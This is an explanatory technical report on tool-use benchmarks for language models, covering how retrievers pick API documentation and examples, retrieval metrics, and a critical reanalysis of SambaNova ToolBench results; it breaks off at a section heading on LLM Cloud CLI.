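# Tool-Use Benchmarks That Retrieve API Documentation and Examples: What They Measure and How Much the Retriever Matters

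## How a benchmark gives a model its tools

A tool-use benchmark is a fixed set of requests, software tools and scoring rules that researchers use to measure how well a language model can operate software. On its own, a language model only produces text. To book a room or query a database, it has to write a call to an API, which is a function or web service that a program can call by name with arguments. A separate program then runs the call and returns the result. To write a correct call, the model needs the function's name, its parameters and the format of their values. Most benchmarks supply this information in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The prompt contains API documentation, which describes what an API does and how to call it, and sometimes also demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair a request with the correct calls.

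Some tool collections are small enough to fit in the prompt in full. Others hold thousands of APIs, so a search component called a retriever picks the few entries that go into the prompt. The score on such a benchmark depends on both the retriever and the model. A capable model can fail because the retriever missed the right document, and changing the retriever can change the score even if the model stays the same.

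### One request, from sentence to score

Suppose a user writes: "Find the Linear issue about the login bug and mark it as done." Linear is a program that software teams use to track bugs and tasks. The request needs one tool that searches the issues and returns an identifier, and another that takes the identifier and changes the issue's status. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) use a request like this in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* to show how one tool can depend on another. Their company, Arcade, runs tool calls for business software agents. In its own optimized toolkits, 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can produce.

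The benchmark starts from a collection of API documents. A typical entry has a name, a sentence or two about the function, the required and optional parameters, and perhaps a sample call with a sample response. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, set out the next steps in general form. Let g be the user's goal and D the whole collection. A retriever R selects the relevant part of the collection:

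D_g = R(g, D)

The language model, in the role of an "action generator" A, turns the goal and the selected documents into a sequence of calls:

C_g = A(g, D_g, O)

Here O stands for any further information in the prompt. The retriever is optional in this scheme. If the collection is short enough, all of it goes into the prompt.

The prompt template of Xu and colleagues opens with instructions to put the API calls in the correct order and write only code. It then gives a list of API functions, the answer format, a list of demonstrations, and the user's request with an empty space for the action. Only the two lists and the request change between test cases. Some models have a built-in function-calling feature and receive the documents through a separate field. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2024) passed API documents to ChatGPT this way, along with two extra functions, one for delivering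 a final answer and one for giving up.

In a single-step benchmark, the model then writes all its calls at once. In a multi-step benchmark, a program runs the first call, adds the response to the prompt and asks the model for the next call, and repeats this until the model stops or reaches a limit. The Linear request suits the multi-step form because the search has to run before the model can see the issue's identifier.

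A model can get a call wrong in several ways even when the prompt contains the right documents. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should move to position (20, 30). The model may pick the wrong function and raise the robot's arm. It may pick the correct function but swap the two coordinates. Or it may wrap the code in an English explanation, so the program cannot run it.

The last component is the scoring rule, which varies widely between benchmarks. Some compare the model's calls with a reference answer, which requires no working software but can penalize a correct solution that uses different calls. Xu and colleagues built a system that executes the calls and checks the outcome, so on most of their tasks a model doesn't have to reproduce the reference calls. In their own tests of business workflows, Partee and colleagues checked that the agent read the right sources and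 made the required changes. Qin and colleagues considered a fixed reference solution infeasible, because web APIs change over time and one request can have endless valid solutions. They instead had ChatGPT judge whether the model had completed each request, and reported the share of completed requests as the pass rate.

### Why benchmarks use a retriever

The original reason for retrieval was the limit on prompt length. In 2023, the LLaMA models that Xu and colleagues tested accepted 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and their version of GPT-4 accepted 8,192. These limits, called context windows, have since grown a great deal, but tool collections have grown too. Arcade's public catalog had about 8,200 tools in September 2026. Partee and colleagues put the combined length of the tools' definitions at roughly 1.76 million tokens, more than any model they evaluated could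 accept.

Much smaller collections can also take up many tokens. Many tools now reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which servers offer tools to language models. Partee and colleagues cite about 55,000 tokens for the 58 tools of five common MCP servers, all in the prompt before the user types anything. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) uses one collection of 456 APIs and another of 257 tools. Each takes up around 60,000 tokens and fits in the context window of the study's model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so retrieval is optional at this size. The reason to use it is partly cost, since the full list is otherwise sent again at every call. A long list can also reduce accuracy because it contains more distractors, which are tools that look plausible for a request but are not necessary for it.

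Developers could instead train the model to use its tools without documents, which works if the set of tools is fixed. But Arcade's catalog can change daily, and each customer adds private tools, so a trained model would soon be out of date.

Many benchmarks skip the search for tools. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, observe that most existing work selects 10 to 20 relevant tools for each task by hand. The extreme case is the oracle condition, in which the model receives exactly the tools that the benchmark counts as correct. An oracle score helps isolate the skill of calling tools, but it poorly predicts how well an agent will do when it has to find its tools in a large catalog.

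### Documents and demonstrations

A retriever can search for documents, demonstrations, or both. A document retriever compares a request in everyday language with a technical description. The user may ask about a "bug" where the document uses the word "tickets". Shi and colleagues found much less word overlap between requests and the correct tools' documents than between queries and documents in standard collections for testing search engines. A demonstration retriever compares the request with other requests. Xu and colleagues retrieved examples from a human-written pool, choosing those whose goals were most similar to the user's.

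The pool of examples can stay small because they required only that every API function appear in at least one example. The number of examples therefore grows in proportion to the number of functions, not the far larger number of ways to combine them. The model has to generalize from the examples to new combinations. For the Linear request, a helpful demonstration might be "Find the issue about slow search and assign it to Ana", followed by a search call and an editing call that reuses the identifier. This shows the order of the calls and how a value passes from one to the next, which the two separate documents may not mention.

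If the retriever misses a document, the model lacks the function's name and parameters unless it learned them in training. Xu and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-4 could select the right function of a public weather service without any documentation. When a demonstration is missing instead, the model still has the documents and lacks only the pattern that the demonstration would have shown. To measure document retrieval, a benchmark can list the tools required for a request and count how many the retriever found. Demonstrations rarely come with such a list because many examples may help to some degree, so the natural test of a demonstration retriever is whether it raises the task score.

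### BM25 and dense retrieval

BM25 is a classical ranking formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the request. It needs no training. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, gives the version behind a widely used piece of search software, Lucene. For a request Q and a document D, the score is a sum over the words q of the request:

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(q) · TF(q, D) / [TF(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − β + β · |D| / L)]

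IDF(q) = ln[1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5)]

TF(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |D| is the length of the document, L is the average length in the collection, N is the number of documents, and n(q) is the number of documents that contain the word. The constants k₁ and β are settings, often 1.5 and 0.75. (The usual symbol for β is b, which has another use below.)

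The IDF factor gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 8,000 documents, a word that occurs in 20 of them has an IDF of about 5.97, and a word that occurs in half of them has an IDF of 0.69. The fraction after it increases with each occurrence of the word in a document, but by smaller and smaller amounts. With the settings above and a document of average length, the fraction is 0.40 for one occurrence, 0.57 for two and 0.87 for ten, and it never reaches 1. The fraction is lower for longer documents, so one occurrence in a document twice the average length gives only 0.28.

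Suppose the collection contains these descriptions: "Mark a Linear issue as done or reopen it", "Create a Linear issue", "Comment on a Linear issue", "Search Linear tickets by keyword" and "List calendar events". The first shares four informative words with the user's request and ranks at the top. The tools for creating and commenting share "Linear" and "issue". The agent needs the search tool before it can do anything else, but that tool ranks fourth, behind the two distractors, because it shares only "Linear" and BM25 cannot relate "tickets" to "issue".

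A dense retriever addresses this weakness. It uses a neural network to turn the request and each document into separate vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It then ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the request's, commonly using the cosine of the angle between them. Texts with related meanings can have similar vectors even if they share no words. The document vectors don't depend on the request, so the system can compute them once and store them.

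The quality of the vectors depends on training. Qin and colleagues trained their retriever on pairs of a request and a relevant API, with a few other APIs as negative examples. This training, called contrastive learning, moves the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Other systems use a general-purpose network that was not trained on tool data. Arcade's system combines a BM25 ranking with a dense one, then reorders the top candidates with another network that processes each one together with the request.

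### Recall, completeness and NDCG

Three measures evaluate a retriever by its top k results. Recall@k is the share of the needed tools that appear among those results. Completeness@k is 1 for a request if all the needed tools appear there and 0 otherwise, so its average over many requests is the share of requests with a complete set. NDCG@k also takes account of the order. Where each tool is either needed or not, a needed tool at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to the score, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.43 at rank 4. NDCG@k is the sum of these values over the first k ranks, divided by the sum for the best possible order.

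The ranking for the Linear request gives the following values:

| k | Tool at this rank | Needed | Recall@k | Completeness@k | NDCG@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark an issue as done | yes | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Create an issue | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 3 | Comment on an issue | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 4 | Search tickets | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 5 | List calendar events | no | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

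For k = 5, the two needed tools score 1 + 0.431 = 1.431. At ranks 1 and 2, the ideal order, they would score 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so NDCG@5 is 1.431/1.631, or about 0.88. If the prompt has room for only three tools, recall is 0.5 and completeness is 0, but NDCG@3 is still 0.61. The agent can then change the status of an issue but can't find the right one, so having only one of the two tools doesn't help this user. Papers often report these measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

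The gap between recall and completeness widens with the number of tools a request needs. If a retriever found each tool with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it would find all six tools of a six-tool request only 53% of the time. Zhang tested retrieval on AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, using requests that needed a median of six APIs. A single dense search had a recall@16 of 0.190. When a language model first split each request into smaller ones, with a dense search for each, recall@16 rose to 0.417. Completeness@16 rose only from 0.020 to 0.035, so the change would barely have helped an agent that needed every tool.

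Dense retrieval often beats BM25 at finding tools, but not always. On the data of Qin and colleagues, BM25 reached an average NDCG@5 of 17.0, a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI 45.4, and the retriever they trained themselves 84.9. Their retriever had an advantage because the same automatic procedure generated both its training requests and the test requests. In Zhang's study, BM25 and a general-purpose dense retriever had nearly the same recall@16 on AppWorld (0.188 and 0.190), but the dense retriever scored much higher on a collection of MCP tools (0.676 against 0.395).

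The same retrieval method can score differently on the same benchmark. On ToolRet, the retrieval benchmark of Shi and colleagues, BM25 has a published recall@10 of 24.6 for web APIs. Partee and colleagues ran their own BM25 on the same category and got 40.4. Differences between BM25 variants are unlikely to explain the gap. When Lù compared five variants on ordinary search collections with the same settings, their average NDCG@10 differed by less than half a point. Differences in the indexed text and the wording of the query are more likely causes. Partee and colleagues therefore compare systems by their improvement over a BM25 baseline run in the same setup, a sensible precaution with retrieval scores generally.

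### From retrieval to the task score

A simple identity connects the retriever's result with the score on the whole task:

S = c·a + (1 − c)·b

S is the task score, and c is the retriever's completeness, meaning the share of tasks for which it found everything necessary. The success rate is a on those tasks and b on the rest. The identity holds for any finished experiment because it only splits the tasks into two groups and adds them up again. It shows how much a better retriever could raise the score. If a and b stay fixed, increasing c by Δc raises S by Δc(a − b).

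Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of the tasks with complete tools, so a = 0.8, and a new retriever raises c from 0.5 to 0.9. If b = 0.1, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.73, a gain of 28 points. If b = 0.6, it rises from 0.70 to 0.78, a gain of 8 points. The same improvement in retrieval raises the task score less when b is larger. The benchmark's retriever sensitivity, meaning how much a model's task score changes when only the retriever changes, therefore depends on b.

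Several things could make b high even though something necessary was missing for these tasks. The model may remember an API from its training, or another tool in the prompt may do the same job as the missing one. The benchmark's list of needed tools may be too narrow, or its judge too lenient. Qin and colleagues cite substitute tools to explain why retrieved tools scored as well as the correct ones on their benchmark.

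Zhang measured all of these quantities in one experiment. An agent attempted 60 AppWorld tasks with the 16 APIs that a trained retriever ranked highest. It succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the set was complete and on 2 of the 39 for which it was incomplete. This gives c = 0.35, a = 1.00, b = 0.05 and a score of 23 out of 60, or 0.38. This suggests that the agent's success depended almost entirely on the retriever finding the complete set.

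The same experiment shows why it is risky to forecast with the identity. With a fixed at 1.00, a perfect retriever should bring the score to 60 out of 60. Zhang also ran the agent with exactly the correct APIs, and it succeeded on 46 tasks. It solved 20 of the 21 tasks from the complete group but only 26 of the other 39. The tasks on which the retriever had failed were also harder for the agent, so a does not stay the same when c rises. Perfect retrieval raised the score by 38 percentage points, compared with the forecast of 62.

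Distractors can change a too. The easiest way to raise completeness is to put more tools in the prompt, but most of the added tools are unnecessary. Suppose that a longer list raises c from 0.5 to 0.9, as before, but the extra tools lower a from 0.8 to 0.6. The score still rises from 0.45 to 0.55 if b is 0.1, but it falls from 0.70 to 0.60 if b is 0.6, even though the retriever finds the complete set far more often. Zhang found that on the 21 tasks with complete sets, the agent did as well with 16 APIs as with only the correct ones, but the sample was small and the lists were short, so it is unclear what would happen with a hundred tools.

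### Two benchmarks named ToolBench

Two unrelated benchmarks are named ToolBench. Xu and colleagues at the company SambaNova published one, with eight tasks, in May 2023. Qin and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, published the other, with 16,464 web APIs, in July 2023. To distinguish them, this report uses the names SambaNova ToolBench and Tsinghua ToolBench. The ToolLLM paper, which introduced the Tsinghua benchmark, lists the two separately in a comparison table.

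Later papers have sometimes confused the two benchmarks. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method for checking tool calls and tests it on Tsinghua ToolBench. Its appendix credits the benchmark to Qin and colleagues alone, but describes it as including a "classic task set" of eight tool environments "such as OpenWeather, VirtualHome, and WebShop", with about 100 instructions each. Those tasks come from SambaNova ToolBench, which has eight tasks with roughly 100 test cases each. The mistake seems limited to the description, since the paper's ToolBench results are for the Tsinghua benchmark's three instruction groups.

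Readers can usually tell which ToolBench a score comes from by its form. Success rates for named tasks such as Home Search or Google Sheets come from SambaNova ToolBench. Pass rates and win rates for groups labeled I1 to I3, or G1 to G3, come from Tsinghua ToolBench.

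## SambaNova ToolBench: documentation and three retrieved examples

Xu and colleagues built SambaNova ToolBench to find out whether companies could operate software with open language models, which they can download and run on their own machines. In early 2023, most work on tool use relied on closed models, available only through a provider's servers, and some companies did not want to send internal data there. The open models performed much worse. On a home-search task, OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded on 77% of requests and Meta's LLaMA on none.

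The paper tests three ways to close this gap: guidelines in the prompt, retrieved demonstrations, and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the tasks, which the paper calls "model alignment"). The models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because Xu and colleagues ran every combination of the three methods, which shows how much the demonstrations contributed with and without the others.

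### The eight tasks

Xu and colleagues collected five of the tasks themselves and adapted VirtualHome, WebShop and Tabletop from earlier datasets. The table includes how many API documents the prompt contained alongside three demonstrations.

| Task | What the model operates | API functions | Documents in the prompt | Demonstrations to choose from | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Weather | A public weather service | 9 | all | 18 | 100 |
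| The Cat API | A service for cat photos | 6 | all | 12 | 100 |
| Home Search | A search form for homes | 15 | all | 10 | 100 |
| Trip Booking | A search form for tickets and hotels | 20 | all | 11 | 120 |
| Google Sheets | A spreadsheet | 108 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| VirtualHome | A simulated household | 40 | 10 | 83 | 100 |
| WebShop | A simulated online shop | 2 | all | 1,533 (Long) or 200 (Short) | 100 |
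| Tabletop | A robot that moves blocks and bowls | 32 | none | 74 | 105 |

Open Weather and the Cat API need one call per user request. The model writes the call as a command for curl, a program that sends web requests. One such command adds a certain cat photo to the user's favorites.

In Home Search, the model sets a series of filters and then submits the search. The public description of one of the fine-tuned models, SambaNova's *LLaMA-30B-toolbench*, includes a full prompt for this task. In it, the user wants to rent a home in Santa Clarita within a price range, with at least 1,700 square feet, two balconies and 3.5 bathrooms. The request requires eight of the 15 functions, and the documents partly fix their order. The location comes first, followed by the choice between buying and renting, the other filters, and then the search. Trip Booking has more conditions. For example, the model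 must set a hotel check-in date if the user wants a hotel, but not if the user wants only tickets.

The remaining tasks require more than choosing functions and copying values from the request. A typical Google Sheets request contains a small table of products and an instruction to change the price of beef to 10, and the model has to work out that this price is in cell C2. In Tabletop, the model may need to write code that finds the top right corner of the table before it can move a block there. In WebShop, it looks for a product that fits a description and a maximum price, using one function to search and another to click, and has to read each page to find the right button. A VirtualHome request can be as brief as "Read book", and the model has to come up with the steps: find a novel, grab it, find a chair, sit down and read.

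### What the retrievers had to choose

The benchmark retrieves both documents and demonstrations. Xu and colleagues retrieved documents with an existing search program, citing the BM25 section of the manual for Haystack, a software library for search. The demonstration retriever ranks demonstrations by the semantic similarity of their goals to the request, which suggests a dense retriever rather than BM25.

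Only two tasks needed the document retriever, which selected ten of 108 documents for Google Sheets and ten of 40 for VirtualHome. On five other tasks, every document fit in the prompt. Tabletop had no documents because the original dataset came with examples but no explicit API definitions.

Each selection was the same size for every model. GPT-4 could accept four times as many tokens as LLaMA and might have had room for more than ten Google Sheets functions. The results don't include the retriever's recall on these two tasks or an oracle run with exactly the correct documents, so it is unclear how many of GPT-4's failures on Google Sheets came from a missing document.

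Google Sheets also seems to have too few demonstrations to meet the paper's own rule that every function should appear in at least one example. To cover all 108 functions, each of the ten demonstrations would have to introduce about 11, but the request about the price of beef, which the paper presents as typical, uses one. Most of the functions therefore probably had no example, and for those the model depended on the ten documents the retriever picked.

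### How the program checked the calls

For single-step tasks, a program executed the model's calls and compared the output with that of the reference calls. For multi-step tasks, the calls acted directly on the simulated environment and only the final state counted. Before running the model's text, the program changed it only by cutting it off at a stop sequence and replacing any access-key placeholder with a real key.

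Xu and colleagues gave the model one attempt per request and had it always choose the most likely continuation instead of sampling randomly. They reasoned that an agent often can't undo an action and try another. The check is strict for requests with many calls. In the Santa Clarita example, one wrong filter among eight calls could change the search and make the whole request fail. If each call had a 90% chance of being right and errors were independent, all eight would be right only 43% of the time.

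Two tasks are scored differently. WebShop uses the reward from the original dataset. VirtualHome has two measures: executability, which is whether the simulator can run the model's program, and the longest common subsequence (LCS), which measures how many steps the program shares with a reference program in the same order. Without demonstrations, LLaMA-30b scored 78.0 for executability and 0.3 for LCS, so most of its programs could run but shared almost no steps with the reference.

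### What three examples added

Xu and colleagues tested each model zero-shot, with API documents in the prompt but no demonstrations, and then with three retrieved demonstrations added. The table gives the scores under both conditions for GPT-4 and three open models, LLaMA-30b, StarCoder and CodeGen-16B. The last two specialize in writing code. The scores are success rates in percent, except for VirtualHome, where they are LCS scores.

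| Task | GPT-4 | StarCoder | LLaMA-30b | CodeGen-16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Weather | 81.3 → 93.0 | 32.0 → 91.0 | 39.0 → 78.0 | 7.0 → 63.7 |
| The Cat API | 97.4 → 96.0 | 71.0 → 84.0 | 49.0 → 84.0 | 78.0 → 72.0 |
| Home Search | 76.6 → 97.0 | 7.0 → 82.0 | 0.0 → 66.0 | 0.0 → 52.0 |
| Trip Booking | 91.5 → 96.7 | 13.3 → 51.7 | 0.0 → 45.0 | 0.0 → 28.3 |
| Google Sheets | 5.7 → 62.9 | 5.9 → 48.0 | 0.0 → 37.1 | 1.4 → 31.5 |
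| VirtualHome | 8.0 → 23.5 | 3.7 → 19.4 | 0.3 → 21.7 | 1.0 → 15.7 |

Most of these gains are very large. On Google Sheets, GPT-4 went from 4 successes in 70 requests to 44. On Home Search, LLaMA-30b failed all 100 requests even though the prompt contained the documents for all 15 functions. In the identity S = c·a + (1 − c)·b, the documents were complete for every request (c = 1) but the model never succeeded with them (a = 0), so a better document retriever could not have helped. Three demonstrations raised a to 0.66. The model couldn't simply copy them, because none of the ten available demonstrations used the same combination of functions as any test request.

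All nine Open Weather documents were in the prompt, so the models' failures give some idea of what the documents left unclear. Xu and colleagues classified each failure by the first of these errors that applied: code that could not run, a wrong function, or wrong argument values. GPT-4 failed on 14% of requests because of wrong argument values, LLaMA on 32%, StarCoder on 23% and CodeGen on 63%. GPT-4 never chose the wrong function, but the open models did on 22% to 30% of requests, sometimes inventing one that did not exist.

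Demonstrations probably helped partly by showing the model what an answer should look like. The paper's guidelines require the model to write only code in a certain format and contain no extra information about any tool. Yet adding them to the zero-shot prompt raised GPT-4 on Google Sheets from 5.7 to 28.6, StarCoder on Open Weather from 32 to 71 and LLaMA-30b on the Cat API from 49 to 88. In the LLaMA case, the guidelines helped slightly more than the three demonstrations. But on Home Search, the guidelines left LLaMA and CodeGen at zero and lowered StarCoder from 7 to 2, so the gains from demonstrations there must have come from something else, such as seeing how several calls fit together.

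Xu and colleagues count the tasks on which each of the three methods helped. They report that, compared with the zero-shot baseline, demonstrations improved performance on all eight tasks for each open model, fine-tuning on seven, and the guidelines on four. When they started with all three methods and removed one at a time, removing fine-tuning hurt performance on five to seven tasks, depending on the model. Removing the demonstrations hurt it on three to five, and removing the guidelines on at most three. They conclude that fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement.

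These counts somewhat overstate the gains. The paper counts an improvement on all eight tasks with demonstrations, but CodeGen's score on the Cat API fell from 78 to 72. Xu and colleagues ran Tabletop only with demonstrations, so it has no zero-shot score for comparison. The count of seven gains from fine-tuning includes WebShop, where StarCoder's score stayed at zero.

The demonstrations also matter much less after fine-tuning. They raised LLaMA-30b's score on Home Search by 66 points without fine-tuning, but only from 85 to 88 with it. CodeGen gained 52 points without fine-tuning and 2 with it. This is probably because the fine-tuned models had already trained on the same demonstrations or on similar examples. For Home Search and three other tasks, Xu and colleagues made the training data by turning the demonstrations into templates, adding more templates, and filling them with different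 cities, prices and dates. For the other four tasks, they used the demonstrations directly.

Every zero-shot prompt contained documents, so the results don't measure how well demonstrations would work alone. The exception is Tabletop, where GPT-4 reached 81.0 without any documents. The LLM Cloud CLI experiments in the next section compare documentation and examples directly, on commands the model has not seen before.

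### The API complexity score

Some requests closely resemble a demonstration, while others need a new combination of functions. Xu and colleagues measure this difference with a score called API complexity, which estimates how hard it would be to turn the best available demonstration into the correct answer by random editing.

Let e be the set of calls in a demonstration, t the set of calls that a test request needs, and D the set of functions in the task. The imaginary editor first goes through the calls in e and keeps or deletes each one with a probability of 1/2. It makes all |e| of these choices correctly with a probability of (1/2)^|e|. It then has to insert each call that t needs and e lacks. For each insertion it picks a function at random, so it is right with a probability of 1/|D|. If t \ e stands for the missing calls, the probability of arriving at the right set is:

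p(t | e, D) = (1/2)^|e| · (1/|D|)^|t \ e|

Suppose a task has ten functions, the demonstration contains four calls, and the request needs two calls that the demonstration lacks. The probability is (1/2)⁴ · (1/10)² = 1/16 · 1/100 = 1/1,600.

The distance d between the request and the demonstration is the negative logarithm of this probability. For each request, the score takes the distance to the nearest demonstration in the whole pool X, then averages over all requests in the test set T:

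S(T, X, D) = average over t in T of [ min over e in X of d(t, e) ]

The distance in the worked example is 10.6 with a base-2 logarithm, 7.4 with a natural logarithm and 3.2 with base 10. The published scores fit base 2 best. Each Cat API request needs a single call. If the pool contains a demonstration of that call, the probability is 1/2, which gives a distance of 1 in base 2, 0.69 with a natural logarithm and 0.30 in base 10. Xu and colleagues also computed the score with their fine-tuning data in place of the demonstrations. It was exactly 1.0 for the Cat API and 1.1 for Open Weather, where the training examples covered every function.

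In base 2, the distance has a simple form:

d(t, e) = |e| + |t \ e| · log₂|D|

Each call in the demonstration adds 1 to the score, and each missing call adds from 1 for WebShop, which has two functions, to 6.8 for Google Sheets, which has 108. With the original demonstrations, the scores are 1.4 for the Cat API, 2.2 for Open Weather, 4.6 for Tabletop, 7.3 for Home Search, 8.4 for Google Sheets, 11.1 for Trip Booking and 12.3 for VirtualHome. The Google Sheets score suggests that a typical request needed about one function missing from the nearest demonstration.

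The formula gives even a demonstration with exactly the right seven calls a distance of 7, because it counts seven decisions not to delete anything. Home Search's score of 7.3 is barely higher. The score therefore mixes the length of an answer with its novelty, and a request that needs many calls can seem complex even if the pool contains its exact solution. WebShop's published score is 0.0, which the formula can't produce for any demonstration that contains a call. Xu and colleagues explain the zero by noting that WebShop has only two functions, each with one argument, and that the examples cover both.

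The formula also leaves out the order of the calls, the values of their arguments and what the paper calls advanced reasoning, such as finding the cell with the price of beef or the right button in the shop. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and mark Google Sheets, WebShop and Tabletop as tasks that need such reasoning. The complexity score predicted little about GPT-4's success with three demonstrations. GPT-4 succeeded on 96.7% of Trip Booking requests, with a complexity of 11.1, but on only 62.9% of Google Sheets requests, with a complexity of 8.4. The open models, though, tended to do worse on the more complex tasks. LLaMA-30b's success rate fell from 84% on the Cat API to 66% on Home Search and 45% on Trip Booking.

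The complexity score also does not account for retrieval errors. It uses the demonstration with the most suitable calls in the entire pool, but the retriever selects demonstrations using only the wording of the request and may miss that one. A task can therefore have a low complexity score and still be hard because the best demonstration never reaches the prompt.

### Did open models match GPT-4?

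Xu and colleagues claim in the abstract that the three methods made open models competitive with GPT-4 on four of the eight tasks: Open Weather, the Cat API, VirtualHome and WebShop. The comparison was uneven because the open models received all three methods, while GPT-4 received only the guidelines and demonstrations. The paper states this difference and explains that OpenAI did not yet offer fine-tuning for GPT-4. The detailed results allow a more even comparison, in which every model received the same guidelines and three retrieved demonstrations. The table gives the best result among the three open models on each task.

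| Task | GPT-4 | Best open model without fine-tuning | Best open model with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Weather | 99.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| The Cat API | 98.0 | 91.0 | 99.0 |
| Home Search | 98.0 | 73.0 | 87.0 |
| Trip Booking | 99.2 | 54.2 | 85.8 |
| Google Sheets | 68.6 | 50.0 | 21.2 |
| VirtualHome (LCS) | 21.7 | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| WebShop Short | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Tabletop | 83.8 | 34.6 | 16.2 |

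Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 outscored the open models on every task in the table except WebShop, where all the models scored zero. With fine-tuning, the open models clearly caught up on Open Weather and the Cat API, the two tasks that need only one call. VirtualHome was close in any case. The claim about WebShop rests on scores of 0.0 for GPT-4 and at most 3.5 for an open model, which are hardly evidence of skill for either.

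GPT-4's zero on WebShop probably had more to do with the format of the prompt or answer than with its ability to shop. When Xu and colleagues gave models three demonstrations without the guidelines, LLaMA-65b scored 41.2 on WebShop Short and the much smaller LLaMA-13b scored 27.6, while GPT-4 still scored 0.0. StarCoderBase scored 23.1, but its close relative StarCoder scored 0.0. Adding the guidelines reduced LLaMA-30b's score from 30.6 to 0.0. These differences are too large and irregular to reflect general ability. A likely explanation is that WebShop accepts actions only in a narrow form, with the search words in square brackets, and that some models did not keep to it. Similarly, Pythia-12b succeeded on 53% of Open Weather requests, but Dolly, a version with extra training to follow instructions, succeeded on none.

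Fine-tuning also made some scores much worse. With three demonstrations but no guidelines, it lowered LLaMA-30b from 37.1 to 4.3 on Google Sheets and from 34.3 to 6.9 on Tabletop, and StarCoder from 48.0 to 15.7 on Google Sheets. Of the 9,704 training examples, only 118 were for Google Sheets and 74 for Tabletop, compared with 1,800 for each of five other tasks. The models may have adapted to the simple, repetitive tasks at the expense of the others. According to the paper, its improved open models still lag behind on Google Sheets and Tabletop. With the same guidelines and demonstrations but no fine-tuning, LLaMA-30b, StarCoder and CodeGen all did better on Google Sheets. LLaMA-30b and StarCoder also did better on Tabletop without fine-tuning, while CodeGen improved slightly with it, from 14.6 to 16.2.

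The claimed gain of "up to 90%" is in percentage points, and the largest gain in the results is CodeGen's rise from 7.0 to 97.7 on Open Weather. The December 2023 workshop version, *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023), reports a maximum gain of 94% and repeats the claim about four of eight tasks.

Xu and colleagues published their code and set up a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It lists results with three demonstrations and marks the models fine-tuned on the benchmark. Without such training, newer open models narrowed the gap with GPT-4 on some tasks. Meta's CodeLlama-34b solved 64.3% of the Google Sheets requests, against 62.9% for GPT-4, a difference of one request in 70. On Tabletop, the best open result was 57.6, from the instruction-tuned CodeLlama-13b, still far below GPT-4's 81.0. The last change to the files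 of qiantong-xu's *toolbench-leaderboard* added these CodeLlama results in late 2023, so the leaderboard does not cover current models.

ToolBench's average score also needs care because it mixes success rates with a reward and an LCS score. It covers eight results and leaves out WebShop Long. GPT-4 averages 68.8 and the instruction-tuned CodeLlama-34b 64.8, a gap of 4 points. Without WebShop Short, on which GPT-4 has a suspicious zero, the averages are 78.6 and 70.3, and the gap grows to 8.3 points. LLaMA-30b averages 49.6 without fine-tuning and 50.2 with fine-tuning and the guidelines, because its losses on the harder tasks almost exactly cancel out its large gains on the simpler ones.

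### How much the choice of examples mattered

Xu and colleagues did not compare retrievers, so they did not measure how much the choice of retriever matters. On six of the eight tasks, the model saw either all the documents or none, so a different document retriever could not have changed the selection. On Google Sheets and VirtualHome, it could have made a large difference.

The gain from zero-shot to 3-shot shows the effect of adding three retrieved demonstrations, but it doesn't separate the value of choosing them well from the value of having any examples. That would take a control run with three random demonstrations. On several tasks, a random choice might have been close to the retriever's. Home Search had only ten demonstrations, so three random ones would include the most useful one 30% of the time, and two random sets of three would share at least one demonstration 71% of the time.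 With VirtualHome's 83 demonstrations, the chance of including the most useful one falls to about 4%. The choice probably mattered more there, and also on Tabletop and WebShop. Any part of the gain that came from seeing the answer format would depend little on the retriever, since almost any example from the task would show it.

One small experiment bears on the quality of the examples. For each Open Weather request, Xu and colleagues hand-picked a single demonstration with the same goal but different argument values, such as another city. This raised success rates by up to 45 points over zero-shot, which they present as an indication of the most that demonstrations could achieve. But in their main results, three retrieved demonstrations raised StarCoder by 59 points and CodeGen by 57 on the same task, so the hand-picked example was not a true upper limit. The two results are hard to compare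 because the number of examples changed along with the selection method. Open Weather was also an easy case for a retriever, with 18 demonstrations for nine functions.

The paper's figures for variation do not help with this problem either. Xu and colleagues ran each job three times with different random seeds. Most of the standard deviations were 0.0, and the largest was 2.0 points. But with sampling switched off, the model usually produced the same answer each time, and the retrieval method and the requests stayed the same. Some randomness remained in retrieval, the public web services and the simulated environments. The figures also leave out the uncertainty from having few test cases. For StarCoder's 82% on Home Search, the standard error from having only 100 requests is about 3.8 points. For GPT-4's 62.9% on Google Sheets, with 70 requests, it is about 5.8 points, and the guidelines'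 improvement to 68.6% amounts to four more successful requests. A test of reliability over repeated runs would also need to vary the wording of the requests or the tools, which these three runs kept fixed.

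## LLM Cloud CLI: documentation compared with examples

In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested documentation and demonstrations separately and together, a comparison that SambaNova ToolBench mostly lacks. They argue that documentation can replace demonstrations. Demonstrations take work to write and can bias a model toward one way of using a tool, while most software already has documentation.

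### The renamed commands

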